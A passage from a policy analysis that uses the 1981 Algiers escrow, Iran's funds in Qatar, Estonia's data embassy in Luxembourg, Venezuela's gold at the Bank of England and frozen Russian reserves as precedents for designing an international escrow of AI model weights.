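The exchange probably succeeded more because both governments wanted it to happen that day than because the agreement was well drafted. Britain was a close American ally, and if the United States had changed its mind after the certificate was issued, the Bank of England would have had to choose between that ally and its contract. It never faced that choice because the assets were in London only briefly before most of them were transferred elsewhere.

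### The security account

The $1.418 billion left over for the banks could not move as quickly, because Iran and the banks had not agreed on how much Iran owed. Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, had to negotiate with each American bank. If they had not agreed after 30 days, either could go to arbitration. Whenever they agreed on a sum or an arbitrator fixed one, Algeria's central bank instructed the Bank of England to pay it. Iran would get whatever remained.

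American companies and individuals also had claims against Iran, for example over broken contracts and confiscated property. The United States agreed to end their lawsuits in American courts and send the claims to the new Claims Tribunal in The Hague. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. Its awards are final, and the winner can enforce them against either government in any country's courts.

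A separate deposit, the security account, guaranteed that Iran would pay American claimants. The United States had six months to transfer Iranian deposits that were still in banks on American soil. Half of each transfer went to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. This arrangement was clever because the hostages were already home by then, and the United States might otherwise have had little reason to keep sending money.

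The security account is in the Netherlands. The two governments chose the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, to look after it. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1981), sets out the terms. A depositary bank opened the account in the name of Algeria's central bank, which again acted as escrow agent. For this work, the Dutch central bank and the depositary received immunity from the courts of each state that joined the treaty. In a note printed in a later issue of the Tractatenblad (1981), Algeria's embassy consented to the choice and asked the Netherlands to protect Algeria's central bank as well. Everyone involved evidently thought that disappointed creditors might try to sue the custodian or seize the account.

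Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. In Case A28, the United States asked the Tribunal to order Iran to restore the balance to $500 million and maintain it (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2021). In December 2000 the Tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since late 1992.

The account still largely worked. Its balance fell because it was paying claims, and Iran could not take back money already deposited. Iran's duty to add more was hard to enforce, since Iran had already recovered its assets and the United States had little left to withhold. A developer's duty to keep depositing new versions of a model could be just as hard to enforce.

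The rest of the 1981 system lasted well. The two governments were still litigating over part of the 1981 transfers in 1986. In 1996 they settled a group of disputes for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. Iran authorised payment of the other $70 million through the same arrangement between Algeria's central bank, the Bank of England and the New York Fed, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996). The custodian had a narrow task and both sides' consent, and it kept working through 15 years of hostility. A tribunal like the Iran-United States one might also suit disputes over AI access, if its members could decide fast enough.

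### Six billion dollars in Doha

The money in Qatar came from South Korea, which had bought Iranian oil and deposited the payments in restricted accounts at Korean banks. The law firm Katten notes that these funds were not frozen under US law. But banks that handled them risked American penalties, so in practice Iran could not use them.

In September 2023 the United States and Iran exchanged prisoners. Iran released five Americans, and the US government issued a sanctions waiver that let the $6 billion go from South Korea to Qatar, according to The Jerusalem Post. South Korea was glad to be rid of the money, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026).

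The money remained restricted after the transfer, in new accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank. Iran could use it only to buy food, farm products, medicine and medical devices, and neither the Iranian government nor any Iranian company could receive a payment. The United States announced this "humanitarian channel" on 18 September.

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, 19 days later. Iran is Hamas's main state backer, and the United States blocked the accounts soon after the attack. The New Arab describes the accounts as frozen again "in practice", which suggests that Washington did not need a formal order. This Is Beirut reports that the funds "were never released". Iran had carried out its side of the exchange before it could spend any of the money.

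On 30 June 2026 Qatar's spokesman said that the country did not own the funds and only managed the accounts as a financial intermediary. Any transfer required the agreement of both Iran and the United States, according to the Qatari foreign ministry's *Iran-US Technical Meetings Continue Without High-Level Talks* (2026). The United States could therefore stop a payment by withholding its consent. In 1981, by contrast, the two governments had agreed in advance on what would release the money, and after that only Algeria had to act.

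### The money in the 2026 war

The United States and Iran went to war in 2026, and the blocked money became a bargaining chip in the talks to end it. The National (2026) reported that Iran demanded $24 billion of its frozen funds in May, half of it up front, and that Qatar denied having offered the money. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement.

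American and Iranian officials described the financial terms of the memorandum of understanding very differently. Iran International's *US says Iran won't get funds upfront under MoU* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, it did not commit Washington to any immediate economic concessions. On 29 June Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that $6 billion would return to Iran and that Qatar held $12 billion in all (Xinhua's *Iran's president says 6-bln-USD frozen funds in Qatar to be released* (2026)). The same day, a US official told reporters that Qatar planned to release $6 billion to buy American food for Iranians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Qatar said the next day that the two sides had not yet agreed on a transfer and that no money had moved.

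The conditions had also grown since 2023, which suggests that a powerful government may find more uses for a deposit the longer it stays within reach. The original deal tied the money to a prisoner exchange and limited it to humanitarian goods. By June 2026 a US official was saying that Iran's funds would remain available only while Iran kept negotiating, and President Trump wanted Iran to spend them on American products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to pay for Iranian damage to Gulf states with "funds extracted from Iranian Accounts" (Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026)). He did not name the accounts in Qatar, but Iran could hardly be sure he meant to exclude them.

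Fighting resumed in July, and The Journal described the interim deal as having collapsed less than a month after the signing. The deal formally expired in August with the talks deadlocked, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why the US-Iran ceasefire collapsed* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's press release *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* shows that Washington was still adding sanctions and enforcing a military blockade in November. As of December 2026, no public report appears to exist that Iran has received or spent any of the $6 billion.

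### Why Algeria could pay and Qatar could not

The biggest difference in design is that in 1981 the United States had to give its permission before the hostages left, whereas in 2023 it could still withhold permission after the prisoners had left. The Algiers Accords lifted the freeze to put the money in escrow. The Qatar deal relied on a waiver that left American sanctions in place around the account, so the United States could still control the money after it left South Korea. It would have much the same control over weights stored abroad under a revocable US export licence.

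Timing made this worse for Iran. In 1981 the first payment followed the hostages' departure almost at once, leaving no time for a new crisis to upset the deal. In 2023 Iran was to spend the money gradually, through a series of approved purchases. Each purchase gave the United States another chance to refuse, when it already had its prisoners back and any payment to Iran would have caused outrage at home.

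Pressure on the custodian mattered too. Algeria had little to fear from Washington, which wanted the payment made. Qatar hosts a large American air base and its banks need access to dollars, but it also wants good relations with Iran, its neighbour across the Gulf. Waiting for both sides to agree was the safest course for Qatar, but it left Iran without the money.

It is hard to say how much a better contract would have helped. Iran could have asked for a single large shipment of food and medicine on the day the prisoners flew home. The United States might well have refused, because it wanted to supervise the spending and was under far less pressure than in 1981, when the hostages had been captive for 14 months. Iran got weak terms in 2023 partly because it had little bargaining power, and a state with no AI programme of its own might have to accept similar terms for a weight escrow.

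A custodian of weights would probably be closer to Qatar's position than to Algeria's. It would have to wait for years and then act against the wishes of a government that could punish it. But the beneficiary would need to receive the weights only once. With a complete copy, it could run the model without asking the custodian or the supplier state to approve each use, whereas Iran could never spend its money in Doha without approval.

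## Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a Luxembourg data centre that both countries call a data embassy. Luxembourg has promised by treaty not to search or seize the copies, and Estonia can use them without asking permission. This gives Estonia much more freedom than Iran had with its money in Doha, which it could not spend because other governments could refuse each payment.

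### Why Estonia keeps copies abroad

Estonia was an early adopter of paperless government, so an attack on its computers threatens the state's records. In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia lost no data, but the attacks strengthened the case for a back-up outside the country.

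Estonia also has to plan for losing its territory, in which case a back-up in Tallinn would be of little use. According to *Резервна копія країни*, a Ukrainian news report (Бондаренко, 2026), the country is preparing to govern from abroad if Russia invades, using cloud services and the Luxembourg site.

The original plan covered ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system, the business register and the database of identity documents, according to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*. A fact sheet from e-Estonia (2020), the government's promotional service, also lists the land cadastre, the pension insurance register and the State Gazette, which publishes the country's laws. With these records, a government in exile could still prove who its citizens are and what it owes them.

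The servers are in Betzdorf, in eastern Luxembourg, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to open the world's first data embassy in Luxembourg*. The data centre belongs to LuxConnect, a company majority-owned by the Luxembourg state. The centre is rated Tier IV, the industry's highest reliability rating, which means that a single breakdown should not interrupt the computers. Luxembourg's state IT centre, the CTIE, is responsible for the site on the host's side. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, Estonia owns the equipment and its Information System Authority looks after security.

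The two governments signed a lease in October 2017 (ERR News, *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu*). The rent is harder to establish. When a Luxembourg member of parliament asked about the costs in 2022, the foreign ministry official at the meeting did not know the lease and could not answer. The minutes are in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7957* (2023), the parliament's file on a later treaty with Monaco.

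### Why the parties wrote a new treaty

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassies and their archives, but it was unclear whether it would cover a rented room in a data centre. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the law professor Ian Walden calls the enforceability of the convention's rules "somewhat doubtful", since much depends on how the host state chooses to treat a rack of servers. The Estonian lawyer Laura Kask says in the same piece that Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

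The two governments therefore stated in the preamble to their agreement that the Convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data. Luxembourg's foreign ministry went further, writing in its notes for parliament that the Convention does not apply to the site and that the agreement only borrows from it. A store of AI weights would have the same problem, so its custodian would need a specific agreement with the host state.

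Under the agreement, Luxembourg keeps the territory but gives up most of its power to enforce its laws inside the room. Officials have sometimes overstated this. Bertuzzi reports that Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, said "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", and the Luxembourg government also calls such centres sovereign territory on its website.

### The agreement article by article

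The prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Its ten articles are in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), the bill to approve it.

Articles 1 and 2 define the terms and require Luxembourg to provide a dedicated space "in full working condition" in return for rent, and to let Estonia's authorised representative in. There is no minimum standard for electricity or network connections, and no penalty for an interruption.

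Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg may not search or requisition them, and nobody may use its courts to attach them or enforce a judgment against them. No Luxembourg official, judge, soldier or police officer may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action. Kazakhstan must report any emergency entry into the fuel bank, but Luxembourg has no such duty under this agreement.

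Under Article 4, Luxembourg must protect the site against intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own sites. In its notes, the ministry interprets this as meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

Articles 5 and 6 protect the contents of the premises. Estonia's equipment and software licences have immunity from "every form of legal process". The data count as Estonian state archives and have the same protection from search and seizure as the premises themselves. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send storage devices by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them. If communications fail, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

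No article of the agreement protects people, so a technician at the site has no immunity. Luxembourg's police could arrest the technician, and a court might try to force them to reveal a password. Weights in escrow would be exposed in the same way if a single employee could unlock them.

Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. Storing a pension register is unlikely to breach this clause, but a host state that wanted to block a release of weights might use a similar clause as an excuse.

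Disputes go to three arbitrators under Article 8. Each side has two months to appoint one, and those two choose a third who is a citizen of neither country. If the tribunal is incomplete after three months, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. That is much quicker than the fuel bank's procedure, in which appointments can take a year. The award is final, but the arbitrators have no deadline for making it. They would apply international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg law.

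Article 9 allows amendments only by mutual agreement. Under Article 10, either side can end the agreement on 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect the data and equipment like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them.

Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement in November 2017 by 58 votes to two, and the site has hosted Estonian data since 2018. The project began in 2015 and took about three years, a third of the time it took to fill the fuel bank. Luxembourg already had a suitable building, and only two friendly governments had to agree.

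### Can the copies run the state?

According to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, the Luxembourg site can store back-ups of registers and is also capable of "operating the most critical services". It can therefore take over those services at once, whereas engineers would have to restore a back-up elsewhere before anyone could use it.

The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), the complete file on the bill, includes minutes from October 2017 in which Luxembourg's parliamentary committee heard that an online attack was unlikely because the centre would have no link to the internet. A store with no outside connection can protect a land register, but citizens cannot look anything up in it. To run public services from Luxembourg, Estonia would have to connect the servers to its users and accept more risk.

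Estonia is also far from being able to move most of its services abroad. The National Audit Office audited them between March and June 2026 and sent its findings to the responsible minister in *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (Riigikontroll, 2026). In June, only 13 of the 122 information systems that the government considers critical could operate outside Estonia. *Estonia’s Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026) reports that the auditor general, Janar Holm, repeated this figure to the Estonian parliament on 12 November. The figure covers every foreign location, so the number ready to run in Luxembourg may be lower. The government had promised to have all the critical systems ready by the first quarter of 2027, which the auditors consider unachievable.

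The auditors give mostly practical explanations. Between 18 and 20 systems need further development before they can run in a cloud, and there are too few qualified IT staff. In three of the ten ministerial areas examined, the cost of hosting abroad is unknown. The owners of the critical systems have not specified how quickly each system must start up abroad or how to test this.

The other 109 systems may have back-ups, but nine years after signing a strong treaty, Estonia still could not count on most of its critical systems working from abroad. A beneficiary of a weight escrow could make the same mistake by negotiating hard over the custodian's immunity and never rehearsing the installation. Its task would be easier than Estonia's, though, because it would have to install one model rather than 122 systems owned by different ministries.

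Riigikontroll also found no criteria for choosing between the data embassy and commercial services such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services. An American cloud is a reasonable place for a country afraid of Russia to keep a back-up, but it would be a poor place for weights that are meant to stay available if the United States cuts off access.

### Monaco's treaty and Saudi Arabia's draft law

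Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. Monaco covers only about two square kilometres, so a natural disaster could destroy every copy of its data held there, and it wanted a site at least 150 kilometres away. Luxembourg now hosts a duplicate of Monaco's government cloud at Bissen. Monaco's agreement fills several gaps in the earlier Estonian one.

| | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
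|---|---|---|
| Seizure of data | No search, requisition, attachment or execution | The same, and no expropriation |
| Remote access by Luxembourg officials | No separate rule | Only with Monaco's consent |
| Entry in an emergency | Luxembourg may presume consent | The same, but it must inform Monaco at once |
| Sale of the site or a new manager | No rule | Six months' notice, except in urgent cases |
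| Supervision | No standing body | A joint commission meets every year |

The rule on remote access would matter most for AI weights, because they can be copied over a network without anyone entering the room. Notice of a new manager would also be useful, because without it a custodian might learn only after the fact that an American company had taken over its building.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft of a general law, the Global AI Hub Law, on 14 April 2025. It would let many foreign governments and companies make arrangements similar to Estonia's. Under the draft, data centres would host a foreign entity's data, applications and services under the law of a foreign country, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes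 three types of hub, including private hubs that a "guest country" would operate alone.

Despite its name, the draft contains no rules for AI itself, and Saudi Arabia had not enacted it by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A hub that can hold any foreign data and applications could presumably also hold model weights.

The law that applies in the hub would then be decisive. If an American developer kept weights in a hub under American law, a US export order would apply there just as it does in California, and a beneficiary state would gain nothing. The application of American law may have been part of the attraction for Saudi Arabia. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status for foreign computers could help the kingdom get AI chips that US export controls had kept from it. A weight escrow would need a hub under the law of the custodian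 or of some other state that the supplier does not control.

### Who owns the copy

Estonia owns the registers, deposited them in Luxembourg and is the only party with a right to them, so the arrangement does not need a release trigger or anyone to certify that one has been met. Luxembourg can keep most of its promise by not entering the server room, whereas a custodian of weights would have to give one party a file that belongs to another.

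The wording of the Estonian agreement would still be useful, because Article 6 covers all data "stored by the Republic of Estonia", whoever owns them. If Estonia lawfully obtained a copy of an AI model and put it on its servers in Betzdorf, Luxembourg would apparently have to treat the weights as Estonian archives, so the developer could not have them seized through a Luxembourg court. Monaco's text is less clear, because one article refers to data belonging to Monaco and another to data that Monaco stores. An escrow treaty should protect whatever the custodian stores, since the developer would normally remain the owner.

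Deciding who should be the tenant is harder. A beneficiary state with its own inviolable room could open the weights whenever it liked, which no supplier would accept, and a supplier state could remove them. The tenant would therefore have to be the neutral custodian, and the other parties would need a way to inspect a room that even the host's police cannot enter.

A commercial escrow agent would probably not qualify for the privilege that Luxembourg gave Estonia, because private companies cannot have it, according to the 2017 minutes. An international body might qualify, since Luxembourg has also made an agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross for a "Delegation for Cyberspace".

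### A promise nobody has tested

In September 2022 Laurent Mosar, a Luxembourg member of parliament, asked what would happen if a third country demanded access to the data hosted there. The foreign ministry's Thierry Ewert replied that Luxembourg could never approve such a request. No such demand appears to have become public, and no court or arbitrator appears to have ruled on either treaty.

Luxembourg has good reasons to keep its word. It wants to be known as a centre of digital trust, and another member, Viviane Reding, warned at the same meeting that even a leak of personal data would be fatal to its image. It is also Estonia's ally in the EU and NATO, so it should find it easy to refuse a Russian demand for the registers. An American demand for the return of AI weights would be much harder to refuse, because Luxembourg is a small country that relies on the United States for its defence,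 and its large financial sector needs dollars.

If Estonia were occupied, a government installed by the occupier and ministers in exile might both claim to be Estonia's legal representative and therefore entitled to the registers. The agreement has no procedure for choosing between them, so Luxembourg would have to decide which government to recognise, at least until an arbitrator could rule. A custodian of weights could face the same choice after a coup in a beneficiary state.

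## Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England stores gold for the Central Bank of Venezuela and has never denied that the gold is Venezuela's. But two rival presidents each appointed a board for the central bank, and each board claimed the right to give the Bank instructions. The dispute has lasted years, and as of December 2026, neither side appears to have received any of the gold. Luxembourg, which hosts Estonia's data embassy, would be in the same position if Estonia had two rival governments.

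### The withdrawal request

The Venezuelan government says London holds 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold, according to *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026). That is just under a million troy ounces, worth about $4 billion at the late October price of roughly $4,070 an ounce. During the litigation, the courts valued the gold at about $1.95 billion, and it made up around half of Venezuela's gold reserves, according to *Deutsche Bank AG London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (Transnational Dispute Management, 2022).

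In November 2018, with its economy in depression and American sanctions tightening, Venezuela approached the Bank of England about taking back some 15 tons of gold, according to a Reuters report relayed in investingLive's *Venezuelan gold sales will continue to be a headwind* (2018). Central Banking's *Venezuela sues Bank of England over refusal to release gold* reports that Venezuela asked for access to $1.2 billion of gold in December and that the Bank refused in January 2019.

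The Bank cited rules against money laundering when it refused to release the gold, according to bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Several news agencies reported that American officials had asked it to refuse. Central Banking's *Bank of England kept gold reserves from Venezuelan government, reports say* notes that the Bank would not comment on any customer.

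When Venezuela made its December request, Britain still dealt with Nicolás Maduro as president, and Venezuela's central bank had only one board. The second did not exist until July 2019. The Bank of England may have had good reasons to hesitate, but its delay gave a rival claimant time to appear.

### Two presidents and two boards

The fullest account of the dispute is in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021). Maduro, president since 2013, claimed to have won another term in May 2018, in an election that Britain considered deeply flawed. In June he appointed a new head of the central bank. The opposition-controlled National Assembly declared the appointment unconstitutional.

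In January 2019 the Assembly declared that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that its own leader, Juan Guaidó, was interim president. Britain and several EU countries gave Maduro eight days to call new elections. He did not, and on 4 February the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, recognised Guaidó as interim president until Venezuela could hold credible elections.

The next day the Assembly passed a law that let Guaidó appoint temporary boards to protect state assets, and in July he appointed one for the central bank. Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared both the law and the appointments void. Guaidó's side replied that the judges were corrupt and working for Maduro.

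Britain's dealings with Venezuela did not fit its statement very well. Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas, Maduro's ambassador stayed in London, and the Foreign Office refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. Even Guaidó's board accepted that Maduro had some control of the country.

The Bank of England had received conflicting instructions from the two boards when Maduro's board sued it in May 2020 for refusing to comply. Five days later the Bank made a stakeholder application, in which someone holding another's property asks a court which claimant to obey. The judge brought the members of both boards into the case and paused the claim against the Bank. This procedure lets a custodian stay out of the dispute and avoid liability for obeying the wrong claimant, but the owner still has to wait.

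Deutsche Bank had the same difficulty with about $120 million that it owed the central bank from a gold swap. At its request, an English court appointed receivers in May 2019 to hold the money. They still had it in July 2023, when Deutsche Bank asked to use it to recover much of what it had paid them. In *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2023), Mr Justice Bright of the High Court rejected the Maduro board's objection that sovereign immunity prevented this. Even though an English court's receivers held the money, repayment was also subject to any necessary licences from the US authorities, presumably because the United States had put sanctions on the central bank.

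### How an English court decides who speaks for a state

The courts had to decide who was president, whether his appointments were valid, and whether the Venezuelan court had successfully cancelled them.

The courts answered the question about the president by applying the "one voice" doctrine. Foreign policy belongs to the government, so if ministers formally recognise someone as a head of state, the courts must too. In 1939 Lord Atkin wrote that "our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter". The judge in the gold case wrote to ask the foreign secretary whom Britain recognised, and the reply quoted Hunt's statement.

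Such a reply is unusual because since 1980 Britain has normally recognised states but not governments. When ministers have made no formal statement, a court examines the facts to see who is actually governing. Maduro's board might have done well under that test, but Hunt's statement prevented the court from applying it.

Under the act of state doctrine, an English court will generally not judge whether a foreign government's official act on its own territory was lawful under that country's law. The doctrine covered the validity of Guaidó's appointments, which he made in Caracas. Maduro's lawyers argued that the whole purpose of the appointments was to control assets abroad, but the UK Supreme Court held that an act done inside Venezuela could qualify even if its effects were felt in London.

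Maduro's best argument was that Venezuela's own highest court had cancelled the appointments. The act of state doctrine does not forbid an English judge from following a foreign court's decision, because doing so does not interfere in that country's affairs. But the foreign court must have acted fairly, and its reasoning cannot contradict the British government's view of who is president.

The case went through the courts as follows.

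| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020 | High Court | Britain recognises Guaidó, and an English court cannot question his appointments |
| 5 October 2020 | Court of Appeal | Britain may also accept Maduro as the president in practice, so the High Court should ask the Foreign Office |
| 20 December 2021 | Supreme Court | Britain recognises only Guaidó, but the High Court must consider the Venezuelan judgments |
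| 29 July 2022 | High Court | The Venezuelan judgments have no effect in England |
| 30 June 2023 | Court of Appeal | They still have no effect, although Britain has stopped recognising Guaidó |

In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered Britain's conduct as well as its words. It noted that Britain and Maduro's government still exchanged ambassadors, and asked whether Britain might regard Guaidó as the rightful president and Maduro as the actual one. The Supreme Court held that judges should not look behind a clear government statement in this way. By then the foreign secretary had joined the case, and his barrister told the court that Britain recognised "one President and one President only".

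In 2022 Mrs Justice Cockerill gave two reasons for disregarding the Venezuelan judgments, according to Twenty Essex, the chambers of two of the barristers for Guaidó's board. The Venezuelan court had treated Maduro as president, which contradicted the British position. It had also given Guaidó's side no notice of the cases or chance to argue. The second reason doesn't depend on recognition, so an English court might have disregarded the judgments anyway. But Guaidó's appointments had legal force in England only because Britain recognised him.

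### After the interim government

In December 2022 the opposition's National Assembly voted to remove Guaidó and abolish the interim presidency. Britain stopped recognising him from 5 January 2023 but still refused to accept Maduro's administration as legitimate, according to Holland's *Going for gold*. The Court of Appeal held that this change was not retroactive. Guaidó had been the recognised president when he appointed his board, so the English courts still could not question the appointment.

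It was still unclear who could give instructions for the gold. Britain recognised neither Maduro nor Guaidó, and the Commercial Court would have to work out how to proceed, as Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* explains. No later judgment releasing the gold appears to be public.

US forces entered Venezuela on 3 January 2026 and captured Maduro. Delcy Rodríguez became interim president, and by April the United States had recognised her government, according to Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026). Two days after the capture, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, signalled to MPs that the Bank would keep withholding the gold, according to *Britain Continues to Withhold $4.8 Billion of Venezuelan Gold* (2026). Britain does not appear to have announced any recognition of Rodríguez since.

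After major earthquakes in June, the interim government and opposition figures agreed on 12 August to "concentrate efforts" on recovering the gold, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery*. Ramón López, an opposition negotiator, said the gold would pass through accounts at the US Treasury, according to bne IntelliNews. In September the Financial Times reported that Venezuela was close to a deal to move the gold to New York, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*.

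No transfer seems to have followed. On 28 October Rodríguez was still demanding the gold and telling the Bank "enough with the excuses" (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). State radio reported the next day that she had told the foreign ministry and the attorney general to start proceedings (De La Cruz, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*, 2026).

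The Bank therefore still had physical control of the gold in late 2026, and nobody in Venezuela could withdraw it. It is unclear why the August agreement was not enough. One possible reason is that a joint press statement does not count as a joint instruction to the Bank. Another is that the British government may not yet have said whose signature it would accept. If ministers returned to their usual practice of making no statement about foreign governments, an English court could presumably decide from the facts who now governs Venezuela.

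### Why immunity would not have helped

The litigation was about who had authority to withdraw the gold, though many press reports call it frozen. The case therefore differs from those in which a government blocks central bank reserves by sanctions. Nobody confiscated the gold or seized it to pay a debt. A promise of immunity like the one Luxembourg gave Estonia would not have settled which board the Bank should obey.

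A host state that wanted to stop a release of AI weights could use the same gap. It could recognise a rival government of the beneficiary state without breaking its promise not to enter the store or seize the contents. The custodian would then have two claimants and a good reason to do nothing. Britain's stated reasons for recognising Guaidó were the flawed election and the Maduro government's repression, and many other countries also recognised him, so the gold need not have been a motive. But if a court may not question a government's statement of recognition, it could not protect a beneficiary from one made to block a release.

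Delay would also harm the beneficiary of a weight escrow more than it harmed Venezuela. Venezuela could not spend the gold when it badly needed money, but the gold roughly doubled in value during the dispute. An AI model locked away since December 2018 would now be mainly of historical interest.

### A coup in a beneficiary state

Suppose a group of colonels seizes the capital of a beneficiary state on 1 March. They arrest several ministers, but the elected president escapes abroad. On 8 March the supplier state cuts off the country's access to a model, and the next day the colonels and the president each send a delegation to ask the custodian for the weights. The colonels control the government data centre where the model would run, while the president has the support of the ambassador in the host state but no suitable computers.

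Nobody disputes that the cut-off has happened. If the custodian were in England, it could make a stakeholder application, as the Bank did. The first ruling in 2020 came 44 days after the Bank applied, which was quick for such a difficult case, and the appeals lasted another three years. The cut-off of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 19 days. The treaty would therefore need its own way of choosing between the delegations.

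Each state could name key-holders when it joins, such as the chief justice, the speaker of parliament, the head of its central bank, its cybersecurity chief and its ambassador to the host state, and let any three of them claim the weights together. The custodian would only have to check the three keys, not decide who was president. But the leaders of a coup could arrest the four officials at home and threaten their families to get their keys. Requiring the ambassador's key would make those arrests insufficient, but it would also give one diplomat a veto.

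The list would also have to change after ordinary elections and retirements, and both delegations would probably arrive with new names. Maduro and Guaidó each made appointments that the other called void. The treaty could delay any change by 90 days, which would exclude everyone the colonels had appointed since 1 March. But if the conflict lasted until summer, the custodian would again have two lists and no way to choose between them.

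The treaty could instead contain its own rule for recognising a government. There are at least three plausible versions:

- **Control of the country.** Britain's 1980 policy asks whether a new regime controls the territory and seems likely to go on doing so. Nobody could answer the second part a week after a coup. The test would also favour the colonels if they held on, and a supplier state might refuse to join a scheme that could give its model to a junta.
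- **A vote of the other member states.** This would take the choice away from the host state, but the members might vote with their allies. In 2019 the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia backed Guaidó, while Russia and China backed Maduro.
- **The last undisputed government.** The government that every member accepted before the crisis could keep its rights for, say, six months. The president would win under this rule, though he would have nowhere to run the model. It works less well after a disputed election. In Venezuela it might have favoured Maduro, whose claim to a new term was the reason for the dispute.

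Any of these rules would also have to bind the host state's courts. The UK Supreme Court treated the one voice doctrine as a fundamental rule of the British constitution. A custodian in Britain would therefore probably need an Act of Parliament requiring judges to follow the treaty's rule even if the foreign secretary recognised the other side.

Suspension is the simplest fix. The custodian would keep the weights until the rivals agreed or one of them clearly won. It would not have to take sides and could not release the weights to the wrong government by mistake. But the supplier state would get what it wanted from the cut-off, and it would have a reason to encourage a second claimant. In Venezuela, seven years passed between the appointment of Guaidó's board and the joint statement about the gold. A time limit would help if the treaty specified who should get the weights when the limit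 expired.

Unlike gold, weights can be copied, so the custodian could give each delegation a copy. The rightful government would then get the model without the custodian having to decide which one it was. Few supplier states would accept this, because the other delegation would get the model too, and a president who returned to power after a coup could not take the colonels' copy away from them.

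A better temporary measure might be for the custodian to run the model itself and offer access to the country's hospitals and power companies, without giving the weights to either delegation. The custodian would need enough chips and engineers to run it, and the colonels might control the hospitals and power companies too. But for the first few weeks after a coup, this is probably safer than releasing the weights, which the custodian could not take back if it had made a mistake. It could still withdraw access to the model.

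## Central bank reserves frozen by the states that host them

The Bank of England kept Venezuela's gold because two boards claimed the right to withdraw it. Nobody disputes who runs Russia's central bank, or that it owns roughly €180 billion at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The European Union has barred Euroclear from paying the money out since February 2022. The United States has blocked Afghanistan's reserves in New York since the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

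### What Euroclear holds

Central banks keep foreign reserves, mostly bonds and deposits in other currencies, to pay for imports and support their own currency. Most bonds now exist only as entries in a register. A depository records who owns them, collects the interest and transfers them when clients trade. One depository, Euroclear Bank, has about 1,800 client institutions and holds some €21 trillion of assets, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

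Much of what Russia owned in 2022 has since turned into cash as bonds paid interest and matured. A client would normally withdraw or reinvest the proceeds, but Russia can do neither, so the cash accumulates on Euroclear's own balance sheet. *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026) reports that sanctioned Russian assets made up €204 billion of the bank's €244 billion balance sheet at the end of September 2026. The €204 billion includes the assets of sanctioned Russian clients other than the central bank. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again* puts the central bank's share at about €180 billion and lists Japan and Britain as the next largest holders of the central bank's reserves.

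### How the freeze worked

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU amended an existing sanctions regulation to prohibit transactions related to managing the Russian central bank's reserves and assets. An EU regulation binds companies directly, so Belgium did not need a court order. Russia still had title to the assets but could not use them.

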